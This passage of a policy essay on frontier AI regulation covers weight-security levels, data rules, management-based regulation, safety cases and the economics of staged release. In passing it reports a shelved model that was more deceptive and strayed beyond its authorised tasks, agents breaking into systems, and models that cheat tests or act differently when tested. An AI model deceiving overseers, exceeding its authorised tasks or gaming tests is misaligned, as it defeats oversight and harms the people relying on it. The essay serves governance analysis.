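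The recommendation rests on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be better if some of those assumptions are wrong. Two have held up well. The risks are still poorly understood and changing fast, as the conflicting trials with novices show. Developers' interests also still differ from the public's, because most of the harm from an epidemic would fall on people other than the developer.

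They also assumed that many safety practices were immature and that developers were best placed to improve them. Evaluation still seems immature, given how quickly a leading programming test stopped being useful. Developers still have the best access to their own models, but outsiders now do more to improve safety practices than this assumption suggests, through work such as Gray Swan's public tests and the British institute's studies of cheating.

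The assumption that regulators have little expertise or information is now the most outdated. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws should give officials information they lacked in 2024, but that doesn't ensure officials can use it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written a year after California's law passed, treats many choices about how to implement it as undecided.

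I put the least weight on the claim that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. To judge a developer's case that its model is safe, an official has to judge the tests behind it, and those tests have the faults described in the previous section. Checking that a system has a good safeguard may be easier than assessing an argument that the safeguard won't be needed.

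Finally, Schuett and colleagues assumed that large developers could cope with legal uncertainty. Such developers can afford lawyers to advise them on a vague principle, but lawyers can't advise on a text they haven't seen. The American government's framework for frontier models was still unpublished in October 2026, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says that outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models it covered.

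Their general advice still seems right to me for evaluations and training, but too cautious for security, where outsiders know a lot and the result is almost impossible to measure.

### Locking up the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights, which are its trained parameters, needs little besides computers to run it without monitoring or safeguards. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, while running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand word fragments. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington should treat these companies' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

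A design mandate suits security because nobody can observe in advance whether the defenses will work. A company can hire people to attack its systems, but even if they fail, a foreign intelligence service might succeed, and a theft may go unnoticed.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop. The higher levels require much more than the lowest two, which consist mostly of ordinary good practice, such as strict password rules and keeping all copies of the model weights on a few monitored systems. The lowest two aren't designed to stop a dishonest employee.

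| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of controls | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits how fast data can leave | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights sit on a completely isolated network, except when serving customers | 8 |

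The limit on outgoing data is meant to make a model's weights slow to steal without disrupting legitimate work, but experts disagree about whether it does. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte a second. That is enough for about 170,000 words of text a second, but a thief would need 23 days to copy the weights. If the company serves customers from 100 such machines and the thief can use all of them, the time falls to under six hours. Some of RAND's experts thought these limits extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

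The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 controls would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. A legislature could therefore require SL2 and most of SL3 with fair confidence, but requiring SL5 would mean ordering something nobody had built. The legislature should also be wary of requiring only a few of the listed controls, because RAND warns that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another, such as a single forgotten copy of the weights.

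Parts of a security mandate could soon go out of date. The basics change slowly, but RAND expected its advice on measures specific to AI to change rapidly. The security levels can also go out of date as attackers improve. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which proposes a national effort to reach the top level, RAND's lead author, Nevo, warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. If a criminal gang in 2028 can do what only a state could do in 2024, the 2024 controls for SL3 will no longer stop gangs. So a statute would do better to name the attackers a developer must withstand and leave the list of controls to a regulator that can revise it.

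SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes more than 50 participants, including people from AI companies, data centres and national security, who are drafting a standard for the top security level. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the levels to the know-how behind AI models and identifies 44 ways to steal it. Know-how is much harder to protect, because an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation. RAND calls the new framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive", which is a reason not to copy it directly into a statute.

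An Illinois law that takes effect in January 2027 requires large developers to protect their model weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. Such a duty needs more detail. ailabwatch, a blog critical of AI companies, complains that OpenAI's "High" security standard is so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company meets it, or which attackers it is meant to stop. A legal duty worded as generally would have the same weakness.

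Crowell's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) reports that Congress has ordered the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to make contractors comply. The requirements must take account of costs as well as benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*. The framework may specify in more detail how systems must be built. It would bind only companies that work for the Pentagon, but it would show whether officials can write such rules well.

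### Data requirements under Article 10

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets requirements for the data used to train and test systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. The provider must also look for biases in the data that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them.

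Decent evidence links poor data to poor results. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The worst misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Standard collections of face photographs at the time mostly showed lighter-skinned people.

But accurate data can still produce a biased system. Suppose an employer used to hire 20% of male applicants and 10% of equally qualified women. A complete and accurate record of those decisions would teach a model to prefer men, so the duty to look for bias matters more than the duty to be accurate. An auditor can also compare how the finished software treats equally qualified men and women, which makes the case for regulating what goes into the system weaker here than it is for security.

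Article 10 of the EU AI Act is closer to a principle than to a design mandate, and it will probably become outdated slowly because phrases like "sufficiently representative" are so broad. European standards bodies supply the detail, and as Schuett and colleagues explain, the law presumes that a firm following their official standards has complied. Those standards are more likely than the Act to eventually contain obsolete instructions.

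The approach doesn't carry over well to frontier models. One can check whether data is representative of job applicants, but a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose to check its data against. To reduce the pathogen risk, the developer should leave out some accurate and relevant documents, which is nearly the opposite aim. Early research on such filtering is encouraging, but Schuett and colleagues thought the problems that training data can cause were too poorly understood for detailed rules, which might have no effect or make matters worse.

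### A required training method

*From Principles to Rules* uses a requirement to train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback as its example of a very specific rule. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. OpenAI helped develop the method, and by 2023 it was the usual way to teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

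If a legislature had made training with human feedback compulsory that year, a strict reading of the law might not have let developers replace part of that feedback with feedback from another AI model, as some were already doing. By mid-2024, Schuett and colleagues could cite research suggesting that intervening directly on how a model represents harmful behaviour internally may work better. The mandate would have been in doubt after about a year, roughly the time the rule in the cost example above needed just to break even.

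Requiring the method would also have been a poor guarantee of safety. The method makes a model more likely to give answers that people rate highly, including flattery if the raters prefer it. An inspector could confirm that the developer had followed the method and learn almost nothing about whether the model was dangerous. Developers would have less reason to look for a better method, since using one would not count towards compliance.

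A mandate lasts longer if it names a function and leaves the technique open. "Monitor the service for attempts to make a pathogen" and "be able to withdraw a model within an hour" will probably still make sense in five years, even if training methods change. Inspectors can check the withdrawal requirement with a drill. The monitoring requirement is harder to check because they also have to find out whether the monitoring catches anything, which involves some of the same problems as testing.

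### Designs that come with a proof

A much more ambitious proposal is to allow only AI systems with a mathematical proof of safety. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for this in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out what developers would need: a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a way to prove that the system stays within them, or at least that it very probably does.

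Proving how a system will behave, if it worked, would solve the worst problem with testing, which is that tests cover only the cases somebody tried. A proof would cover every case its assumptions allow, including a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

The objection is that nobody has such a design for a frontier model. The main difficulty is knowing what to prove, since computers can increasingly do the work of proving it. A theorem that a model will never help a novice make a pathogen would need a mathematical account of what novices already know, how they might combine harmless answers, and which biological procedures work. If that account is wrong, the model could be dangerous even if the proof has no errors.

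Proofs are more useful for smaller parts with precisely defined functions. RAND's SL5 controls include mathematical verification of key hardware, and a lawmaker could reasonably require a proof that a device never lets out more than a set amount of data. That requirement would make the model harder to steal, but it would not establish anything about how the model behaves.

Supporters could answer that the law sometimes has to demand what doesn't exist yet. Montgomery and colleagues discuss such "technology-forcing" standards, which no available product can meet, and warn against making them too strict or too narrow. When the United States set such limits on car exhaust in 1970, carmakers said they couldn't meet them, won several delays, and then largely met them with catalytic converters. But engineers could already measure exhaust and had some idea of how to clean it, and people could go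 on buying cars in the meantime. A law that required a proof of safety today would stop the release of new frontier models until somebody made a breakthrough, which might never come. A legislature may decide that the danger justifies this, but it should then debate the law as a ban.

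## Can firms be required to manage the risks themselves?

A performance standard needs a good test, and a design mandate needs a precaution that the regulator knows will work. For the worst risks of advanced AI, a government may have neither. It can still order developers to look for the risks, write a plan to control them, and follow it. This approach is called management-based regulation, and its supporters prefer it to bans, performance standards and design mandates. It has a fairly good record with factories and food, but those problems were easier in some important ways.

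### When officials can neither measure nor prescribe

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide a firm's work into planning, acting and output. A management-based rule intervenes at the planning stage, a design mandate when the firm acts, and a performance standard at the output stage. Which works best depends mainly on how cheaply the government can measure the harm and how similar the firms are.

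| | Firms are alike and technology is stable | Firms differ or technology changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm is cheap to measure** | Performance standard or design mandate | Performance standard |
| **Harm is costly to measure** | Design mandate | Management-based regulation |

The few companies that train frontier models are fairly alike, which seemed to weaken the case against uniform rules. But Coglianese and Lazer say uniform rules also require technology that stays much the same over time, and frontier AI clearly doesn't. A design that suited every developer in 2024 could be wrong for every developer in 2026. So frontier AI does belong in the bottom right cell, mostly because it changes so fast.

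Meat inspection is a clear example. American inspectors used to look at carcasses and smell them, which doesn't reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but fresh meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results come back, and every plant works a little differently. Since the late 1990s, regulators have therefore required each plant to map its process and find the points where it can stop contamination. The plant sets a limit at each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, then monitors it and records what it does when something goes wrong. This system is called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). The plant chooses the points and limits itself because it knows its machinery better than inspectors do.

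### The argument for leashes

Coglianese and Crum want the same approach for AI. They call it a leash, in contrast to the fixed guardrails politicians usually ask for.

Their first argument is that a fixed rule works only if the regulator already knows the right action or result. A law might forbid developers to use racial data, for example, but a model can still learn to discriminate by race using postcodes, and the ban could stop a careful developer from checking whether it does. They also argue that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules, since developers keep reconfiguring models and feeding them new data. Their third argument is that a rule that blocks dangerous uses of AI may also block useful ones.

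The last argument, from Coglianese and Crum, is that the law should keep managers and engineers checking their systems from training until long after release. They compare this to a leash, which works only while somebody holds it, rather than a guardrail, which works unattended. A developer would have to document what its system is for, list the ways it could fail, have people attack it to find weaknesses, fix what they find and repeat the process. General-purpose models would face stricter requirements than simple ones. So would systems with a bad record, and the regulator might have to approve the developer's plan for those.

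They accept that narrow products such as AI-assisted brakes can face ordinary performance tests, and that a law could require a chatbot to give a crisis line number when a user asks about self-harm. They see such rules as additions to the requirement that firms manage their own risks.

For frontier models, the arguments about knowledge and speed are strong. The argument about lost discoveries matters less when a rule would block help with making a pathogen. One of Coglianese and Crum's own examples weakens their argument about attention. In 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing an Arizona road. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't work out what she was. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night. Perhaps it would have, but the car already had a human supervisor, who was allegedly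 watching television on her phone.

### Factories that had to write plans

The best evidence comes from a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals. In the 1980s, residents of Woburn blamed pollution for a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases, and campaigners seemed likely to win a state law banning or phasing out many toxic chemicals. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes how industry negotiated a milder law to avoid the bans. From 1989, firms that used large amounts of toxic chemicals had to trace them through their plants and write a plan for using less, which a state-authorised planner had to certify. Firms did not have to carry out the plan, but about 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of it.

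Fourteen states adopted laws of this general kind. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared manufacturing plants in those states with plants elsewhere, following just over 31,000 in total. Plants under planning laws made larger cuts in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. This advantage seems to have disappeared after about six years. Comparing states gives better evidence than comparing firms that chose to plan with firms that didn't, because firms that volunteer may be more careful to begin with.

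Bennear's figures come from the plants' own reports, so part of the difference could be a change in reporting. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a paper on pollution prevention plans, notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower the releases plants report, depending on how well regulators can check them.

The effect most likely fades because firms find the easy savings in their first plan and have less to find in later ones. Reviews also become routine. Running out of easy savings may matter less for AI, since every new model brings new problems, but a safety team writing its ninth risk report in three years could easily start copying from earlier ones.

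The bigger difficulty in applying this evidence to AI is that many of the factories acted on their plans because wasting fewer chemicals saved money. The Massachusetts authorities even told them to look for changes that made economic sense. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens, however, saves a developer almost nothing. The factory studies show that firms required to look for improvements will make more of the ones that benefit them. That is useful, but a government would need much more from an AI developer.

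Food safety is a harder case, because a plant can seldom expect anyone to trace an illness to it. After HACCP began, *Salmonella* became roughly 10 to 60% less common in American meat, depending on the product, and the combined rate of seven bacterial illnesses fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer admit that these before-and-after figures don't rule out other causes.

Research on voluntary environmental management systems is also mixed. Many studies link them to lower pollution, but British facilities that adopted them did not have fewer accidents, even though they kept better records and had better-trained staff. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash conclude that the benefits of such strategies are unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make them the main means of environmental protection.

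### Safety cases

Pollution and food poisoning happen often enough for regulators to count cases. An AI catastrophe would be more like an explosion on an oil platform, which may not happen for decades but can kill many people when it does. For such dangers, some regulators require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an installation is safe enough to operate.

Britain adopted safety cases for offshore oil after a fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in July 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, found that workers had started a pump without knowing that its safety valve was away for maintenance. The platform had a permit system to prevent this, but staff did not follow it properly. A government inspector had visited the month before and noticed nothing seriously wrong. Cullen wanted operators to submit safety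 cases proving to a stronger regulator that they had found their major hazards and controlled them. This requirement was sensible, but its effect is hard to measure because it covered every British installation, which left no similar group of platforms without safety cases for comparison.

A safety case can also fail completely. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, finished the year before, should have identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified when it presented the work as complete. The officials and consultants who should have caught this did not. Almost everyone involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. An AI developer that has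 released a dozen models without a disaster could make the same mistake on much weaker evidence.

### From a promise to a legal duty

Leading AI developers already have something like a management plan, usually called a safety framework. A typical framework lists a few severe dangers and sets a threshold for each, such as the ability to give a novice substantial help with making a pathogen. The developer tests its models against the threshold during training and before release. If a model reaches it, the developer must add safeguards. A senior manager or committee then decides whether the safeguards are good enough for release.

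A company can rewrite its commitments to manage risk as long as they are voluntary. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for instance, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That may be commercially understandable, but it means the least careful company can lower the standard for everybody.

A legislature can require developers to write a framework, to follow the one they have, or both. Coglianese and Lazer show how enforcing only existing promises can backfire. Suppose a firm thinks a review of its operations has a 10% chance of finding a $1 million saving. The review is worth $100,000 to the firm, which will carry it out if it costs less than that.

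Now suppose the law makes the firm act on whatever it finds, and there is also a 10% chance that the review will turn up a $2 million precaution that benefits only the public. The expected value of the review to the firm falls to minus $100,000, before counting the cost of the review itself, so the firm would rather not do it. An AI developer would have a similar reason to avoid testing a model for pathogen skills if the result could oblige it to hold back a profitable model. A law that enforced only voluntary promises would encourage developers to do less testing and make fewer promises.

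The law therefore has to require developers to look for dangers as well as respond to them. At a minimum, it should list dangers that every framework must address, require tests at set stages, stop developers from quietly changing a threshold when a model is about to cross it, and make them keep records that an outsider can check. It also needs a penalty large enough to matter to a company with billions in revenue. The state laws that already require frameworks differ in how much they require.

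### OpenAI's shelved model

Internal rules can stop a release even without much legal pressure. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November and said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

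OpenAI gave up a planned launch in a very competitive market, which counts against the view that company frameworks are only public relations. A company that cared only about appearances would probably have released the model and kept quiet about the tests.

Outsiders could confirm that GPT-6.1 Astra was not released in October and that another model was released soon afterwards. They could also test the later model, which had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison. But outsiders can't rerun tests on an unreleased model, so they had to rely on OpenAI's account of how badly Astra did and whether safety was the only reason for cancelling its release. A cancelled release also doesn't mean that a company has stopped using the model internally.

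The public also hears much less about close decisions that end in release. If managers waived a requirement for another model, few people outside the company could find out. One shelved model shows that OpenAI's rules can stop a release, but a regulator would need the records of the releases that went ahead to know how reliably they do so.

### Paper plans, low bars and weak regulators

Critics of management-based regulation worry most that firms will write plans to satisfy the inspector and change little else. American food safety programmes gave them plenty of evidence. When the Department of Agriculture closely reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, nearly always including an incomplete hazard analysis. The Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors only once a year, and about half the time the production line chosen for inspection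 wasn't running, so the inspector could do little except read the firm's own paperwork.

A dishonest firm can falsify those records, and a merely cautious one can leave out any hazard that an inspector is unlikely to notice. This is a problem for the whole approach because the law relies on firms for their knowledge of hidden dangers, which are the ones they can most easily conceal.

Audits help, but an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Having the regulator assign the auditor would be better, even if the developer still pays. Legal protection for whistleblowers matters at least as much, because an engineer who watched a model fail a test may be the only person able to contradict a report that it passed. Neither remedy would reveal a danger that everyone in the company had honestly missed.

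A second complaint is that the firm sets its own standard. The usual answer is to add minimum requirements. American meat plants, for example, had to meet limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella* as well as write their plans. A similar law for AI could let developers design their own frameworks but require basic security for model weights and prohibit them from releasing a model that has failed their own test. Each added requirement reduces the flexibility that makes the approach attractive, so the minimums should cover only precautions that nearly all competent developers would accept.

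The most serious objection is that regulators may not be able to tell a good plan from a bad one. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could generally judge only whether a plant was following its plan, because they lacked the expertise to judge the plan itself. Officials in two of the largest inspection offices said that reviewing all the plans under their jurisdiction could take up to five more years. An AI plan left unread for five years would be useless, since the models it described would probably be gone.

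Officials could review safety plans in advance more easily for frontier AI than for chemicals. The American rule on chemical accidents at work covers more than 25,000 sites, far too many for officials to approve every plan beforehand. The United States has so few frontier developers that a modest team could read every framework before it took effect and question the people who wrote it. The team would need unusually good staff and access to internal evidence of the kind METR has had in its reviews of Anthropic.

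Even excellent staff would have to decide whether a developer's tests prove anything. Coglianese and Lazer concede that the conditions that make other rules difficult also make it hard to say what good management is. If nobody can measure how much a model helps a novice, neither the developer nor an auditor can reliably tell whether the model has crossed the developer's own threshold. Requiring firms to manage their risks assigns the measurement problem to the people best placed to work on it but doesn't solve it, so a government that considers the remaining danger intolerable will need something stricter.

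### Rules that follow the company

A management plan belongs to a company, which is one reason this approach fits well with Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate large developers instead of particular models. They point out that American law already treats banks and insurers this way, because risky financial products change too quickly to regulate one by one.

Some dangers have little to do with the properties of any one model. A company may be careless with the secrets behind its training methods, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its internal safety systems. Dangerous abilities are also likely to emerge during training, when a duty on the company already applies but there is no finished model to classify.

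Regulating the company also avoids some disputes about compute thresholds. With such a threshold, states would have to decide whether to count work repeated after a training run crashes, computing power used to generate artificial training data, and computing power used to run a model that keeps learning after release. If they decided differently, the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. Annual spending on AI research is easier to establish, although a statute would have to count subsidiaries together to stop a company from splitting its budget.

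Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what the covered companies should have to do. They think the main task for now is to help the government and the public learn how large the risks are, which favours duties to investigate, keep records and report. A company-wide duty could also cover models a developer uses only internally, including any it has decided not to sell. AI can do damage from inside its developer's own systems, as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in the summer of 2026 showed.

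## Should release wait while the harms are still being learned?

OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because the public did not have it yet, but a developer that has published a model's weights can no longer withdraw it. Waiting to learn more before taking an irreversible step has value, which economists have tried to estimate. For AI, that value depends largely on whether the dangers become clear as time passes or only when people use the model.

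### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness before anyone knows how valuable the untouched land will prove. A government that preserves the land can develop it later, but it cannot undo development. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. The OECD credits all three with the idea of quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

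Suppose (the figures are invented) that an AI model would bring its users $100 million of benefits a year for two years. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it would do $600 million of damage a year. The expected damage is therefore $60 million a year, which leaves an expected net gain of $40 million a year, or $80 million over the two years, so releasing the model now looks sensible.

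But suppose everybody will know after a year whether the model is dangerous. A developer that waits gives up the first year's $40 million. It can then release the model only if it is safe, and that option is worth 90% of $100 million, or $90 million. Waiting is better by $10 million, even though immediate release had a positive expected value. Knowing whether the model is dangerous raises the value of the second year from $40 million to $90 million, and that $50 million increase is the quasi-option value.

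If the developer could withdraw the model, it would do better to release it at once. It would gain $40 million in the first year and $90 million in the second, because it would keep selling the model only if the model was safe.

So far, the example assumes that the developer will find out whether the model is dangerous even if nobody uses it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "independent learning" and note that Arrow and Fisher had assumed it too. If only use reveals the danger, a developer that waits a year learns nothing and must still release the model without knowing whether it is dangerous, which is worth $40 million. It could also release the model to 5% of users first. The table gives the value of each choice in millions of dollars.

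| First year | Can withdraw; time reveals danger | Can withdraw; only use reveals danger | Cannot withdraw; time reveals danger | Cannot withdraw; only use reveals danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 130 | 130 | 80 | 80 |
| Test on 5% of users | 92 | 92 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| Wait | 90 | 40 | 90 | 40 |

The small test is never much worse than waiting, and it is the best choice when release is permanent and only use reveals the danger. This assumes that 5% of users are enough to reveal the danger and do only 5% of the damage that a full release would. The second assumption fails for an open-weight model, because a single copy is enough for anyone who wants to misuse it. But the developer can run the test on its own servers, where the model can still be withdrawn, before publishing the weights.

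### Does time reveal the danger, or only use?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the danger over time. In their model, each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some of the sectors that adopted it will then be unable to give it up. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. Society should therefore adopt the new technology first in the sectors where the damage would be smallest, then in the others as it grows more confident.

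In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. By their formulas, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, about 3% of sectors should be using it after 20 years, 29% after 30 and 78% after 40.

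If the new technology grows 1.8 points faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A better technology should spread more slowly in this model because the damage is proportional to the technology's power, so a faster-growing technology does more harm in the sectors that cannot abandon it. A short delay also gives up little compared with the gains still to come. Acemoglu and Lensman admit that the right values for these parameters are hugely uncertain, so the order of adoption is a more useful result than the dates.

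Without regulation, companies may adopt AI in the wrong order. A social media company, for example, might profit from AI that spreads disinformation and so adopt it early despite the large harm to the public. A uniform tax delays adoption by every company but can't change which ones adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest barring the most dangerous sectors from using AI until a set date and leaving the rest free to adopt it. They call this a regulatory sandbox, though the term usually means a supervised trial with a limited number of users.

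*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that only use reveals the danger, which changes the advice a great deal. In the model, if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the rate of adoption, so a government that waits learns nothing.

If the government can withdraw AI later, it should sometimes allow full use even when it expects a loss in the first period. Let b be the benefit per period, d the damage if AI is harmful, µ the chance that it is, and δ the weight on the second period. Full use brings b − µd in the first period and (1 − µ)b in the second, when the government keeps AI only if it is safe. The weighted total is positive if µ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). (The manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its calculation gives a plus.) With the figures from the earlier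 example and equal weight on both periods, the government should allow release if the chance of harm is below 28.6%. If it could learn nothing from release, the limit would be 16.7%.

When AI cannot be withdrawn after release, the right policy depends on what the government believes at the start. If it expects AI to do more good than harm, it should still limit its use somewhat, because it may find out too late that it was wrong. If it expects more harm than good, it may still want to allow a little use to find out whether it is right. Gans likens this small amount of use to the cost of running an experiment.

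Each assumption about learning is right for some harms. Laboratory tests are informative when a product behaves much the same outside the laboratory. Gans points out that they are less informative when people change their behaviour in response to AI, as students might if it could do their homework. Before release, testers can find out whether a frontier model can break into a computer, but not how many criminals will prefer it to the tools they already have.

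Neither model is a good guide to a rare catastrophe, because both treat the absence of bad news as fairly strong evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI model is dangerous, and a dangerous one has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an epidemic each year. After a year of full release with no epidemic, the chance that the AI model is dangerous is still 19.98%, so the public has borne a year's risk and learned almost nothing. The developer can learn more from use by watching for smaller signs, such as people trying to get help with a pathogen, but only if it runs the AI model itself.

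A second paper by Gans, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), compares four policies for two competing technologies whose harms are uncertain. A ban on research into a technology known to be harmful does worst, and a ban on using it does somewhat better. A tax equal to the harm does at least as well as a ban on use, and liability does at least as well as the tax. The tax applies only to a technology already known to be harmful, whereas liability also makes companies consider harms that nobody has proved yet. A ban removes the incentive to improve a harmful technology enough for its benefits to outweigh its harm.

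This ranking depends on the harm being modest. In the main version of the model, the harm is never larger than the benefit of a technology that has improved twice, and Gans says that much larger harms strengthen the case for prohibition. The model allows for companies that can't pay for all the harm they cause, but in it they can always pay for at least half. The developer with $50 billion in assets could pay only 5% of the cost of a $1 trillion epidemic, so the ranking is more convincing for harm from faulty code than for harm from pathogens.

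### Developers who expect good news

Taxes and liability influence developers through what they expect to pay, and an optimistic developer will expect to pay too little. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) centers on this problem. In its model, a developer can sell an algorithm to everybody at once or try it on a limited group first. Trying it on a larger group is more likely to reveal how harmful the algorithm is, but the algorithm also does more damage in the meantime. The developer and the regulator honestly disagree about the risk. The developer is more optimistic, and the regulator can't tell by how much.

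Making the developer pay for harm afterwards may not prevent a release that the regulator expects to do more harm than good, because the developer may expect less harm. Suppose the regulator expects $100 million of harm, the developer expects $20 million, and the algorithm would earn $50 million. The developer releases the algorithm because it expects to pay only $20 million, even though the law would charge it for the full harm. If the two agreed on how much harm to expect, this approach would work perfectly.

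A tax based on the regulator's own estimate solves part of the problem. Once the test results are in, the regulator can charge nothing for a beneficial algorithm and take all the revenue from a harmful one, so even a very optimistic developer will withdraw a harmful algorithm. The tax doesn't solve the earlier problem of how many people to include in the test. An optimistic developer expects the test to go well and underestimates the harm it will do, so the developer wants a larger test than society should allow. The right tax would be higher for more optimistic developers, but that would give every developer a reason to pretend to be pessimistic.

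The regulator can avoid this by setting the size of the test directly. In the model, the best number of testers, up to a maximum of κ, is

**κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α))**

N is the population size, and κ is the size of the smallest group certain to reveal the harm. A group of m people reveals it with probability (m/κ)^α. Λ is the expected gain per user from acting on the results, divided by the expected loss from exposing one more person now.

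In an invented example with a population of 1 million, κ = 100,000, α = 0.5 and Λ = 0.1, the best test has 25,000 people and a 50% chance of revealing the harm. A developer that thought Λ was 0.2 would want 100,000 testers. If the regulator caps the test at 25,000 people, every developer at least as optimistic as the regulator will use the whole allowance, so the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes.

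Under the full policy, the regulator allows general release if the expected harm is low enough from the start. Otherwise it orders a limited test, after which it either approves the algorithm for everybody or has it withdrawn. This two-stage policy gives the best possible result in the model, even when developers can't pay for all the harm they cause. If release is irreversible, a test has no value in the model, so the regulator either allows or forbids release at the start.

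The policy beats an ordinary tax per user, but Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax confiscating the revenue of any developer that departed from the right test size would do equally well. Kaplow and Shavell made the same point about limits in general.

The argument is weakest in its treatment of the regulator. The model measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so the regulator is right by definition when it disagrees with the developer. A real regulator that overestimated the danger would allow tests that were too small and withdraw useful models. There is also no neutral way to settle who is right. Guerreiro and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, both Turing Award winners, disagree about whether AI is a serious threat.

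Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in an earlier paper with the same title, recommended mandatory testing together with liability. In that version, the developer and society agreed about the risks, but the developer also chose how novel to make its algorithm, and more novel algorithms had more uncertain harms. Testing alone was not enough, because a developer that did not pay for harm would still design something too risky and hope it passed. Liability gave the developer a reason to design more carefully, and testing presumably caught the harms too large for it to pay for.

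The 2026 version treats the algorithm as already designed, so liability can no longer influence the design. It also adds hidden optimism among developers, which makes liability less effective. Real developers choose their designs and may also be too optimistic. The two versions together therefore support combining approval with liability more than relying on approval alone.

### Free development up to a limit

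In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) assume the regulator has even less information, and doesn't know what the developer will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything at all. They look for the rule with the best worst-case result, as Kang does for consumption. Development can't be undone in their model, because people who have learnt to build a bomb will always know how. The developer also wants to go further than the regulator would with the same information, for example because some of the harm falls on others.

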